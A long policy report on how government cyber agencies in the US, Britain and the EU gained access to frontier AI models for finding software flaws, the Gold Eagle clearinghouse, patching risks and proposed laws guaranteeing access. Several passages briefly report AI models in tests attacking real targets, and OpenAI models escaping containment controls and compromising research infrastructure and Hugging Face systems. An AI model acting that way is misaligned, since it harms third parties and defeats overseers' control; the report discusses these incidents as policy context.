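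CISA also has trouble checking whether a fix worked. It can look at its Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation dashboard, but that relies on agencies to keep their information up to date. It can also scan agencies' systems from the internet, but many agencies have blocked the addresses it scans from, according to IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026). The directive orders agencies to allow CISA's scans and to confirm every quarter which of their addresses outsiders can reach. These scans still can't check internal machines, so for those CISA has to rely on the agency's own report or the dashboard.

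### How Gold Eagle is supposed to work

Directive 26-04 deals with flaws that are already public, while Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the White House launched on 14 July 2026, is meant for undisclosed ones. Its legal basis is Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, which gave the Treasury 30 days to set it up in consultation with CISA, the NSA and ONCD. Gold Eagle opened 12 days after that deadline. Under the order, the clearinghouse is supposed to stop organisations from scanning the same software, find and confirm flaws, and coordinate the patches. Participation is voluntary, and Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix a flaw.

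The CERT Coordination Center, run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has helped people report flaws to software makers since 1988. It practises coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer privately and publishes the details only after the developer has had time to prepare a patch. Since 2020 it has done this through a website called VINCE (Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment), which CISA uses for its own disclosure programme.

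Under the arrangement that CISA explained in August, someone who has found a flaw with AI submits it to a separate Gold Eagle platform, where software checks the report and discards duplicates. Reports that meet the standards for coordinated disclosure then open a case in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Early accounts had described Gold Eagle's reports as going directly to VINCE. The Carnegie Mellon centre can contact the vendor, and the vendor writes the patch. People who find flaws without AI can still use VINCE directly. A White House official said that the government would use closed models, including Mythos, to look for flaws itself, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

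The clearinghouse could save a good deal of work in the early stages of handling flaws, but it would help less with repairing them. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine, in *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, that it "risks optimizing the wrong bottleneck". He said that every security team he had worked with had more repairs than it could finish before AI arrived. He added that the list of exploited flaws had passed 1,600 entries and that federal agencies were missing the deadlines.

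Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, doubts that Gold Eagle can handle even the early steps at this scale. She told Cybersecurity Dive that the Carnegie Mellon centre doesn't have the money for enough analysts. Without more analysts, reports could wait for weeks or months, much as in the example of 500 reports a week. The institute's spokesman, Paul Ruggiero, replied that software would analyse and rank the reports before they reached the centre's staff. This would help with duplicates and obvious mistakes, but someone would still have to negotiate with vendors, some of whom will dispute the finding or not answer.

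Gold Eagle also can't prevent much duplicate scanning, because researchers around the world will keep testing whatever they like and reporting directly to developers. Moussouris thought it more realistic to stop federal agencies from duplicating each other's scans. That would still be useful if, for instance, CISA and the Treasury were both about to scan the same open-source library.

### Who should be trusted with unpatched flaws?

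The Treasury's lead is the most disputed part of the design. The choice has some logic, since large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos and the Treasury already works with them on security. But finders and vendors share dangerous information only with people they trust. Moussouris said they had built that trust with the Carnegie Mellon centre over decades and had working relationships with CISA, while the Treasury "has neither the coordination mission nor those relationships". Alex Stamos, chief security officer of Corridor, which sells security for AI-written code, noted that Congress gave this job to CISA. He would prefer the government to restore CISA's staff rather than build something new.

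The Treasury's own security has since come into question. Bracken (2026) reported in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* that in late November an intruder got into some systems at the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which investigates money laundering, and the bureau took some of them offline. Nothing connects the break-in to Gold Eagle, whose disclosure cases are stored in a system at Carnegie Mellon, but the break-in could still make a software company hesitate to report an unfixed flaw to the Treasury's clearinghouse.

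Moussouris also objects to storing so many unpatched flaws together, because hackers could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place" instead of having to break into more than a thousand companies and open-source projects. Officials said in July that they were building a way to share the flaws without leaking them. The law firm K&L Gates, in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), adds that the Carnegie Mellon institute is a federally funded research centre, a legal form meant to let companies share secrets with an independent body that doesn't compete with them. That form protects companies from their rivals but not from foreign intelligence services. The risk depends mostly on how long flaws stay in the store, so a shortage of analysts or patches would make it worse.

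Legal protection for companies that report flaws is also uncertain. It comes mainly from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which also exempts what they share from public records requests. A senior official told reporters at the launch that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress let the act lapse. At the time, Congress had extended it only to 30 September 2026. K&L Gates warned that even with the act in force, a company shouldn't assume that it covers a report sent through a university. Individual researchers have only a Justice Department policy against prosecuting people who test software in good faith. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and any administration can change it.

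The private sector has launched its own coordination projects: Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat, Akrites from the Linux Foundation, and Athena from Chainguard. Stamos thinks these make the government's version unnecessary. Lorenc, whose company runs Athena, hopes to work with Gold Eagle and expects people to settle on a "flowchart" of whom to tell first. He doubts that anyone will report to the government first, but thinks it is the place to go when a flaw needs a national response. In August, California also announced a programme to find vulnerabilities and harden networks across state systems and critical infrastructure, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

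The case for the clearinghouse is strongest at the end of the process, when someone has to tell a water company that a flaw matters and what to do about it. The government knows which industries foreign hackers and criminal gangs are targeting, which software vendors usually don't, so it can tell developers what to patch first. Many industrial systems can't be patched, and their operators need advice on other ways to protect them. Lorenc called this "a really important role for the government". Moussouris also sees "real value" in a clearinghouse that confirms flaws and sends the fixes to everyone affected, if the government does it well.

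No one can tell yet whether it does. The White House announced in July that Gold Eagle had begun taking in and ranking vulnerabilities, but neither the White House nor CISA appears to have published how many Gold Eagle has confirmed, passed on or helped to fix. Moussouris wanted the government to record a baseline at the start, such as how long vendors were taking to patch, "or nobody will ever know if this helped".

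The administration has also planned an information sharing and analysis centre for the AI industry. Banks, power companies and other sectors already have such centres, where competitors exchange warnings about attacks. AI companies would share what they learn about threats, including flaws in their models, and brief the government so that it could alert others. President Trump's AI Action Plan assigned this work to the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and ONCD. Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, told reporters that a draft memo was circulating among the agencies and that there was no timeline, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Gold Eagle launched six weeks after the order for it, so the delay is probably due more to priorities than to procedure.

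### When a patch takes down the network

AI helped to find PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. About 70% of websites use PHP, a programming language, and on 21 October 2026 the FBI, the NSA and CISA urged everyone to patch immediately or take the affected systems offline. On 17 November the NSA's internal network for classified information went down, and the agency staggered the arrival of staff at its headquarters. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the PHP patches, telling Fox Business that patching had "caused some of these systems to not come back up".

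Unnamed people familiar with the outage supported Clayton's explanation. The NSA described only a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" and said its critical work had continued. According to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026), The Record reported that it was still unknown whether AI or people had found the flaw, so AI's role is less certain than the patch's.

Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) pointed out that, of the several outages that week, this is the only one officials have publicly tied to AI. A network router failure grounded flights across the country, and Microsoft said its own problems had nothing to do with AI or hacking. But two anonymous people told Nextgov/FCW that most of the outages seemed to come from rushed patching. Clayton was more careful when he testified to Congress on 18 November, calling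 the outages separate incidents linked to maintenance and saying that "the rate of patching" was increasing. Every patch carries some risk that the system won't restart, so more patches will mean more outages even if nobody is careless.

CISA's three-day rule didn't cause the NSA's outage. The directive doesn't cover classified networks, and the outage came almost four weeks after the October warning. But civilian agencies will face the same choice under the directive, with less time to test.

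A simple calculation shows when it is worth delaying a patch to test it. Suppose a patch has a 2% chance of taking a system down, three days of testing would cut that to 0.5%, and a break-in does 20 times as much harm as an outage. If *h* is the daily chance that someone breaks into the unpatched system, waiting three days adds expected harm equal to 3 × *h* × 20 = 60*h* outages, while testing prevents 0.015 outages. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if *h* is below 0.00025, or one in 4,000 a day.

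These numbers are invented, but judging by them, the directive seems to set roughly the right priorities. A public web server with a flaw that attackers are already using will be far above that threshold, so the agency should patch it at once and accept an occasional crash. An internal classified network that outsiders can hardly reach may well be below it, so the NSA could probably have spent a few more days testing there. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that companies warn their customers before taking systems offline for a big patch.

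## Access for cyber agencies outside the United States

CISA at least belongs to the government that can delay an American model's release. Foreign cyber agencies have to look for flaws in much of the same software, but the best models come from American companies, and twice in 2026 foreign users missed out on access because of their location. Britain has had the earliest access, through voluntary arrangements. The European Union has the strongest legal powers, but its cyber agency got its first Mythos model five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

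### How Britain's testers and defenders work together

UK AISI belongs to the science and technology department and the NCSC to the signals-intelligence service, so test results have to be passed between different parts of government. Much of what they share is then published as advice. About a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, ministers cited UK AISI's test in the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*. UK AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, explains how defenders can use AI. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the government had worked with the NCSC on advice to companies and regulators about Mythos, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The advice was largely to get basic security right, because many ordinary precautions also make these models less effective.

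When UK AISI discovered in July that agents in its tests had attacked real targets, it briefed the NCSC the same day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

Specialists from UK AISI and the NCSC have also worked together to help teams scan the government's public code with frontier models. The teams met weekly in mid-2026, in sessions run by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the science department. Over a month, nine public bodies spent £13,000 on tokens and reported 407 findings, according to the UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. The nine bodies have since fixed all the critical ones. One team passed each repository through six AI agents in turn, each checking the previous one's work, and then had a person verify every line.

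One critical flaw was in the automation behind an important digital service. Anyone can propose a change to public code on GitHub, but GitHub normally restricts which automated jobs a stranger's proposal can start. This job started when someone posted a comment, so the restriction didn't apply. The job copied text from the comment into its deployment settings, and a later step treated that text as part of a command. An outsider could therefore run code by putting it in a comment, and perhaps steal access tokens stored in the automation and use them to tamper with the service.

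CISA has published nothing comparable about its own scans. The British findings cost about £32 each, excluding the cost of the staff who checked them. The findings include flaws that departments already knew about and had protected against. The government hasn't said whether any team used Mythos.

The teams concluded that the model mattered less than how they divided up the task, and that many models at or near the frontier scan code about equally well. If that is right, lacking the newest model hinders an agency less in scanning code for defense than in evaluating capabilities, which requires access to the model being evaluated. However, the teams examined only public code, and the case study gives no side-by-side results. A second phase will extend the work to closed code.

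The NCSC's operations director, Paul Chichester, has said the government is finding flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to find, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*. In July the NCSC announced a more ambitious project, Cyber Shield, in which "red" AI agents would look for weaknesses in British networks while "blue" agents detected and contained attacks, Futurescot reported. This would resemble permanent detection testing, but some of the research it depends on has not yet been done. In October the government announced £130 million for finding vulnerabilities with AI and improving the country's defences. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) gives the sum in euros, but its dollar conversion fits pounds.

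### Why companies share models with Britain

The companies' published agreements with Britain promise very little. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agree to continue their research on AI capabilities and security risks. Most of the rest is about public services, science and start-ups. It does not entitle UK AISI to a model before release, and its last clause makes it voluntary and not legally binding. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* has the same clause and goes only slightly further, suggesting a possible programme for sharing technical information. UK AISI also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

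In practice the companies have shared a good deal. UK AISI wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. The AI minister told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), that the institute had tested more than 30 models by April 2026. In June it tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before Anthropic released them.

Britain's institute had a harder time getting access at first. Rowe's *MPs on AI* describes a 2024 parliamentary committee report that found the institute couldn't get some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at the AI summit Britain hosted in November 2023.

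The most likely reason for the change is that the institute became useful to the companies. Its experienced testers attack a developer's model before criminals do, and report what they find while there is still time to fix it. The developer also risks little, because UK AISI can't stop a release. In the June debate, a peer complained that the institute had found ways around Fable 5's safeguards and that Anthropic had launched the model anyway. The minister didn't dispute this or take up the peer's call for a legal power to delay such launches.

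The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, attributed its access to "trusted relationships" in a September letter to a parliamentary committee, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. But he acknowledged in the same letter that Anthropic hadn't provided its latest model.

### How ENISA got Mythos 5

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises member states and helps them work together, while national agencies help defend their own governments' networks. heise online's *Anthropic* reported that Politico asked eight European cyber agencies about Mythos in April and found that only Germany's had been in contact with Anthropic. Anthropic later declined to meet with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

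IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that George Osborne, a former British chancellor who led OpenAI's talks with the EU, wrote to the European Commission offering access to a new model. He said the company was also contacting member states.

Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco at the end of May, and within days the company offered to let ENISA join Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would be the first EU agency to get Anthropic's Mythos model. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported that the EU still had to set up a secure way of using it, and that an ENISA official confirmed the agency had no active access yet. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), published by the Brussels think tank CEPS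 on 17 June, nevertheless listed ENISA among the recipients, probably because of the offer.

The two sides then argued for months over the type and scope of access, and the American export order made agreement harder. On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 "and is testing it now", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

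ENISA therefore seems never to have had access to Mythos Preview. After the April announcement, CISA waited nine weeks for a Mythos model and ENISA waited about 22. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA didn't get. The Commission hasn't said whether "testing" means measuring the model or using it to look for flaws, or whether ENISA can share what it learns with national agencies.

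### What the AI Act lets the Commission demand

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the Commission powers that no British body has. Under Article 91, it can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself if the documents don't show whether the provider is complying with the act, or to investigate "systemic risks" from the most capable models. The act's preamble includes offensive cyber capabilities among those risks.

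For such an evaluation, the Commission can demand access to a model through its API or other technical means, including source code. It can also appoint independent experts to do the testing. If a company refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under the act's original timetable, the duties on companies began on 2 August 2025 and these enforcement powers took effect a year later. The Commission could not have used them in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, or in late May, when the company made its offer to ENISA. The approaching date might have encouraged Anthropic to make the offer, but Regnier credited "constructive engagement" and nobody involved appears to have mentioned the act.

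The powers don't suit a cyber agency that wants to scan code. Only the Commission can use them, not ENISA or a national agency, and they exist to check a model's risks and its provider's compliance. On a plain reading, the Commission couldn't invoke Article 92 to have ENISA run Mythos on a hospital's patient-record software. A cyber agency could benefit from the results of an evaluation, as CISA might from CAISI's, if the act's confidentiality rules allowed the Commission to share them.

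The act also does little to secure access before release. It generally doesn't apply to testing and development before the provider puts a model on the EU market, which is when UK AISI does much of its work. If a company withholds a model from Europe, as Anthropic appears to have done at first with Mythos 5.1, it can argue that the model isn't on the EU market and that the Commission has no right to evaluate it. Supplying the model to even one European customer would weaken that argument.

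### Germany, Australia and Norway

In April, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) got further than other European agencies toward access to Mythos, but it had only held conversations with the developers. Its president, Claudia Plattner, said that the agency hadn't been able to test Mythos but that the developers had given it some insight into how the model worked, according to *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026). CISA was in roughly the same position at the time. There appears to be no public information on whether the BSI has since received a Mythos model of its own.

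Australia agreed with Britain in May to share expertise on testing and new AI capabilities while it was still setting up its AI Safety Institute, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). In September, reports emerged that an AI model under test had targeted an Australian government website, which gave Australia reason to be interested in this work.

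In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, from November, ministers agreed to explore sharing good practice in testing AI. Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, and its Norwegian counterpart, NSM, would handle the cybersecurity side.

Neither arrangement guarantees access to a model. Both could still save the smaller partner a lot of work, since realistic test networks take months to build. But a country that relies on British evaluations also relies on Britain's access to the models, which proved less dependable than it seemed.

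### When Washington decided who could test

The June export-control order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 barred all foreign nationals, including the staff of allied agencies, from using the models. Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to a peer in the Lords debate. American agencies lost the models too. The difference between American and foreign users became clearer after access returned on 1 July, because foreign institutions' use of Mythos remained "in limbo", according to Bloomberg. Britain seems to have had better access than most other countries, since UK AISI was running Mythos 5 in its own tests by 25 July.

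On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to vetted American organisations only. It was the first time the company had left UK AISI out of pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for this, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times story.

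Later that month Politico reported that ONCD, the White House cyber office, had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems first, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". But weeks earlier, UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either US agencies had finished testing that model very quickly, or the policy was less consistent than the official suggested.

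The request fits the early access to new models that Executive Order 14409 offers the US government. In June, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, had already described this access as an exclusive American preview. It differs sharply from the plan announced in 2024, when the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* said the two countries' institutes would "work seamlessly" on testing.

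The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report that Reuters summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. UK AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since 1 September, nearly six weeks before the reversal, and it's unclear whether the institute ever tested that model. OpenAI did give the institute an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

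Other governments can do little about such decisions in the short term. After the June order, the Commission warned that security measures shouldn't discriminate against partners. Germany's interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, urged his country to take AI seriously, warning in Newswav's *Minister* that Germans could quickly be "among the victims". The Financial Times reported in August that Britain's Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to the newest models.

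Britain's longer-term plan is to make itself harder to cut off. The minister in the Lords debate said the government was putting £1.6 billion into British AI companies and hardware to supply technologies that other countries can't do without. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, wanted Britain to train its own model for "millions of pounds, not billions". A model trained for that amount would almost certainly be far behind Mythos. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, hoping for a global agreement, according to RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026).

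An agency that can't get a restricted model can also wait for an open-weight one. UK AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, did about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. ENISA's wait for Mythos falls within that range, so ENISA might have lost little by using an open model for code scanning instead. But Lord Tarassenko argued that Britain shouldn't depend on Chinese models "for obvious reasons".

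### Law, money, expertise and trust

| Agency | First known access to a Mythos model | Legal right to the model | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Mythos Preview, by mid-April 2026 | None | Capability evaluation |
| CISA | Mythos Preview, about 10 June 2026 | None | Scanning government code |
| ENISA | Mythos 5, by 10 September 2026 | None of its own; the Commission can demand access for evaluations | "Testing", purpose not stated |
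| BSI | None confirmed | None | None known |

Britain's lead over the EU is weak evidence that a voluntary system works better than a legal one. Britain had spent more than two years building a testing institute by the time ENISA asked for Mythos. The Commission lacked its powers for most of the period, and they serve a different purpose from the access ENISA wanted. They will be properly tested only when the Commission demands a model that its developer would rather not share.

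Comparing Britain's access over time is more informative. In 2024, UK AISI lacked access to some developers' models. It now tests the most restricted ones before release, though it still has no power to compel access. Its expertise is the most plausible explanation, though money paid for much of that expertise. The companies also had more reason to want outside testers by 2026, because their models could do more damage.

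Trust is harder to measure, but ENISA's experience over the summer suggests that it takes time to establish even when a company is willing. Anthropic had made its offer by 1 June, but ENISA still needed secure systems and agreed terms before it could start.

None of this helped UK AISI get Mythos 5.1 on release. The institute was as skilled and well funded in September as in August, and OpenAI still trusted it with GPT-6 Astra. While the best models are American, a foreign agency seems to need the developer's consent and for the US government to consent or at least not object.

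These conclusions rest on a handful of agencies, mostly dealing with one company over eight months. The public record may also omit some of the most important users. Anthropic didn't name the 40 or so additional organisations that received Mythos Preview in April, and an intelligence service that had the model would have good reason not to disclose it.

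## Should access be guaranteed?

UK AISI lost early access to Anthropic's newest model in September 2026 through no fault of its own, and CISA had no rule it could invoke while it waited for Mythos Preview. Several members of Congress and some developers now want the law to require government testing or access. Their proposals differ considerably, and so far none of the bills appears to entitle CISA to use a model itself.

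### What a guarantee would have to specify

Senator Mark Warner's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, unveiled in July, is one of the most detailed proposals. It would require developers to give the NSA a frontier model before releasing it. The table compares the bill's terms with what CISA would probably want for searching federal code or testing its own alarms.

| Choice | Warner's bill | What CISA would want |
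|---|---|---|
| Which agency? | The NSA's AI Security Center | CISA's own scanning and red teams |
| Which models? | Any that perform well, or could be modified to, at tasks posing a serious national risk | The few that are best at finding and using flaws |
| With safeguards? | The NSA gets the model itself, so it can run it without the developer's outside filters | Ordinary trusted access for most code, fewer refusals for detection testing |
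| When? | At least 21 days before release | Before release, and for as long as the model is useful |
| For what? | Testing, followed by advice to the developer | Defensive scanning and detection testing |
| On whose computers? | A secure NSA test-bed | The developer's service or an isolated federal system |
| Who pays? | Subsidies for outside users, but other federal agencies cover their costs | Congress or the developer |
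| What if a developer refuses? | At least $100,000 a day, after seven days to comply | A penalty large enough to matter |

Under this bill, Anthropic would have had to provide Mythos Preview to the NSA by 17 March 2026, 21 days before the Glasswing announcement. Anthropic might have disputed that, because the section's heading refers to "public release", while its text covers any model that a provider "introduces into interstate or foreign commerce". It's debatable whether sharing a model with a closed list of partners counts as either.

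A deadline tied to release also does not cover models that a company keeps internal. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest internal models are no longer safe to release, according to an Axios story in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The NSA would have no right to see such a model, even though it could still be stolen or escape from a test.

### Why defenders want a right

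The argument about time is that waiting for access uses up defenders' head start. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October, calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can use advanced AI before attackers have widespread access to it. If open-weight models match Mythos Preview after four to seven months, the lag UK AISI found for earlier models, CISA spent a third to a half of its window waiting for the model. In prepared remarks quoted in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner’s AI plan* (Curi, 2026), Warner similarly said that the worst security failures often come when officials "recognize a threat but fail to act until after a crisis".

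A second argument concerns who decides which defenders get access. Even OpenAI doesn't want AI companies to be "the sole determinants of who gets access to our tools", its head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, told CNN in April (Gold, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, 2026). In practice, OpenAI still makes many of these decisions. In September it committed $1 billion to help defend water systems, the power grid, local governments and community banks. The priorities are sensible, but the money is credit for OpenAI's own products, and the company wants recipients to use it within six months, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026). A small utility that builds its security checks around these tools might have to start paying for them in the spring of 2027 or stop using them.

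The third argument is that a company can withdraw voluntary access. But the US government was involved in both of the best-known cases, which is awkward for supporters of a guarantee. The White House was probably responsible for most of CISA's wait, and it had reportedly asked Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A law that bound only developers might have left CISA waiting for permission from ONCD. To prevent that, Congress would have to name CISA as a recipient, set a date, and tell the White House that the agency didn't need separate approval to use the model.

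### Would a guarantee slow releases?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, thinks compulsory testing would create a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues. He expects models to wait for tests while China catches up, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). His view has already influenced policy. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an earlier version of June's executive order had a 90-day review, and media reports indicate that Sacks dropped his opposition after the administration cut it to 30 days.

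The bills address part of this objection by setting deadlines for the government. Under Warner's bill, a developer can release its model after 21 days even if the NSA hasn't finished testing it. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, have proposed a stricter system in their American AI Security Act. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could extend that by another 30, but a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

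A short deadline limits the queue by letting companies release some models before testing is finished. Suppose three companies submit models on the same day to a team that needs ten days for each and can only test one at a time. The team starts the third model on day 20 and, under Warner's bill, the company can release it the next day. A longer deadline makes most defenders wait longer too. A 60-day review would use up about 30% to 50% of a four-to-seven-month lead over open models, unless hospitals and utilities could use the model in the meantime.

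Developers also worry that guaranteed access to a model will become the power to block its release. Warner's bill mostly avoids this problem. The law firm King & Spalding notes in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) that the bill requires neither approval before release nor fixes for problems the NSA finds. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill comes much closer to licensing, since release would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

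But the government can stop a release without an access law. In June, it took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline with an export-control letter. A statute with published limits might therefore better protect developers from sudden intervention, if it also restricted how the government uses its other powers. Senators made much the same point in August in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Sen. Schiff's office. They asked the administration what public standards it used to restrict models, and wrote that clear rules would preserve the incentive to build trusted American models.

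### Trade secrets, theft and CISA's own lapses

Warner's bill would require developers to hand over a model's weights, the numbers set during training, along with the files and software needed to run it. The NSA could then use the model on a network with no connection to the developer. Anyone who stole this material could also use the model permanently. If an agency instead uses the model through the developer's service, the weights stay with the company, and the developer can cut off a stolen account.

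AI companies have more to protect than their model weights. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they haven't given outside evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. Warner's proposed Risk Board, which would design the tests, would include experts from AI companies. These experts would have to disclose their interests and stay out of decisions that directly benefited their employers. These rules should help, though rivals could still learn something from the discussions.

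CISA's record gives developers a reason to be careful. In January 2024, intruders used a flaw in an Ivanti remote-access device to break into its Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which held chemical plants' security plans. Only days before, CISA had ordered other agencies to deal with flaws in the same product. It later told the affected companies that it had found no evidence of stolen data. More recently, its cloud credentials were reportedly exposed on GitHub.

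The Ivanti break-in is a good argument against storing weights at CISA, because an intruder who copied them would keep them after CISA had fixed the flaw. The exposed credentials show how hosted access could go wrong too. Someone who found a working password for CISA's account could use the model as CISA, at least until the developer noticed, and perhaps read the list of unpatched flaws the model had already found, which may be more valuable to them than using the model. Credentials that expire within hours, a log that the developer also monitors, and separate storage for findings would reduce the danger considerably. CISA could accept those conditions before getting a more permissive model.

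Developers' own security isn't perfect, either. OpenAI's October proposals describe how its models, while being tested with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to contain them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure. The models also compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Refusing CISA access wouldn't remove such risks, but each extra copy of the weights would give thieves another place to steal them from.

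### Defence that turns into offence

The NSA defends classified networks and spies on foreign ones. A model that finds an unknown flaw in a router could help with either job, but spies can no longer rely on the flaw once the manufacturer patches it. Semafor's *View* argues that the real purpose of the government's early-access framework is to give it a head start in both offence and defence, which is one reason to keep the process private.

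The section of Warner's bill that creates the duty doesn't restrict what the NSA may do with a model. It directs the agency to share relevant guidance with developers, but the NSA could do that and still keep secret a useful flaw in someone else's software. The lack of restrictions might be the hardest point for Anthropic to accept, since its dispute with the Pentagon began over limits on the use of its models. A compulsory handover without such limits would settle that sort of dispute in the government's favour.

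Congress could require an agency that finds a flaw through guaranteed access to report it to whoever can fix it, with narrow exceptions. It could also give that access to a civilian agency such as CISA, which has no foreign intelligence mission and whose job is to get flaws fixed. But this would offer limited protection if the agency had to pass the model or its findings to the NSA, so a law would also need to cover sharing.

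### A spy agency or a civilian one?

Supporters of the NSA can point to its technical staff and knowledge of foreign hackers. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The disadvantage for CISA is that the results are secret.

OpenAI wants CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to do the job instead. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June, would make CAISI the main federal institution for frontier model safety. The most capable models would have to undergo CAISI's evaluations, but its role would be only to recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments" (quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, liked the proposal. He argued that having a civilian agency run mostly unclassified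 tests was the way to avoid a licensing system, whereas secret tests could become one without anyone deciding that they should.

The argument about secrecy is persuasive, though OpenAI also has an interest in an evaluator that can't stop its products. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that most of what the plan relies on, including the standards and the institutions to assess companies, doesn't exist yet.

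CAISI is a civilian body, but that hasn't kept it open or influential. In June, administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, then head of ONCD, told it to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. Transformer reported that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June shutdown, but that its results had little effect on the decision. Neither the government nor the companies had a legal duty to take its results into account. A law that moved testing to CAISI would therefore also have to let it publish its results and require someone to respond to them.

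The Energy Department's national laboratories are a third possibility. They have classified facilities, supercomputers and many scientists, and Horizon suggests they could take on evaluations if CAISI's role shrinks. But their staff know more about nuclear weapons than about defending a county's computers, so CISA would still have to interpret the results for its own audience.

### Should staff come first?

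For code scanning, restoring CISA's staff would probably do more good than a legal right to the newest model. DHS's annual budget for one employee in a critical position would pay for roughly ten months of AI scanning on the scale of the British trial. The tokens are cheap compared with the people who check the results and deal with the repair backlog. CISA can also use other models for ordinary code.

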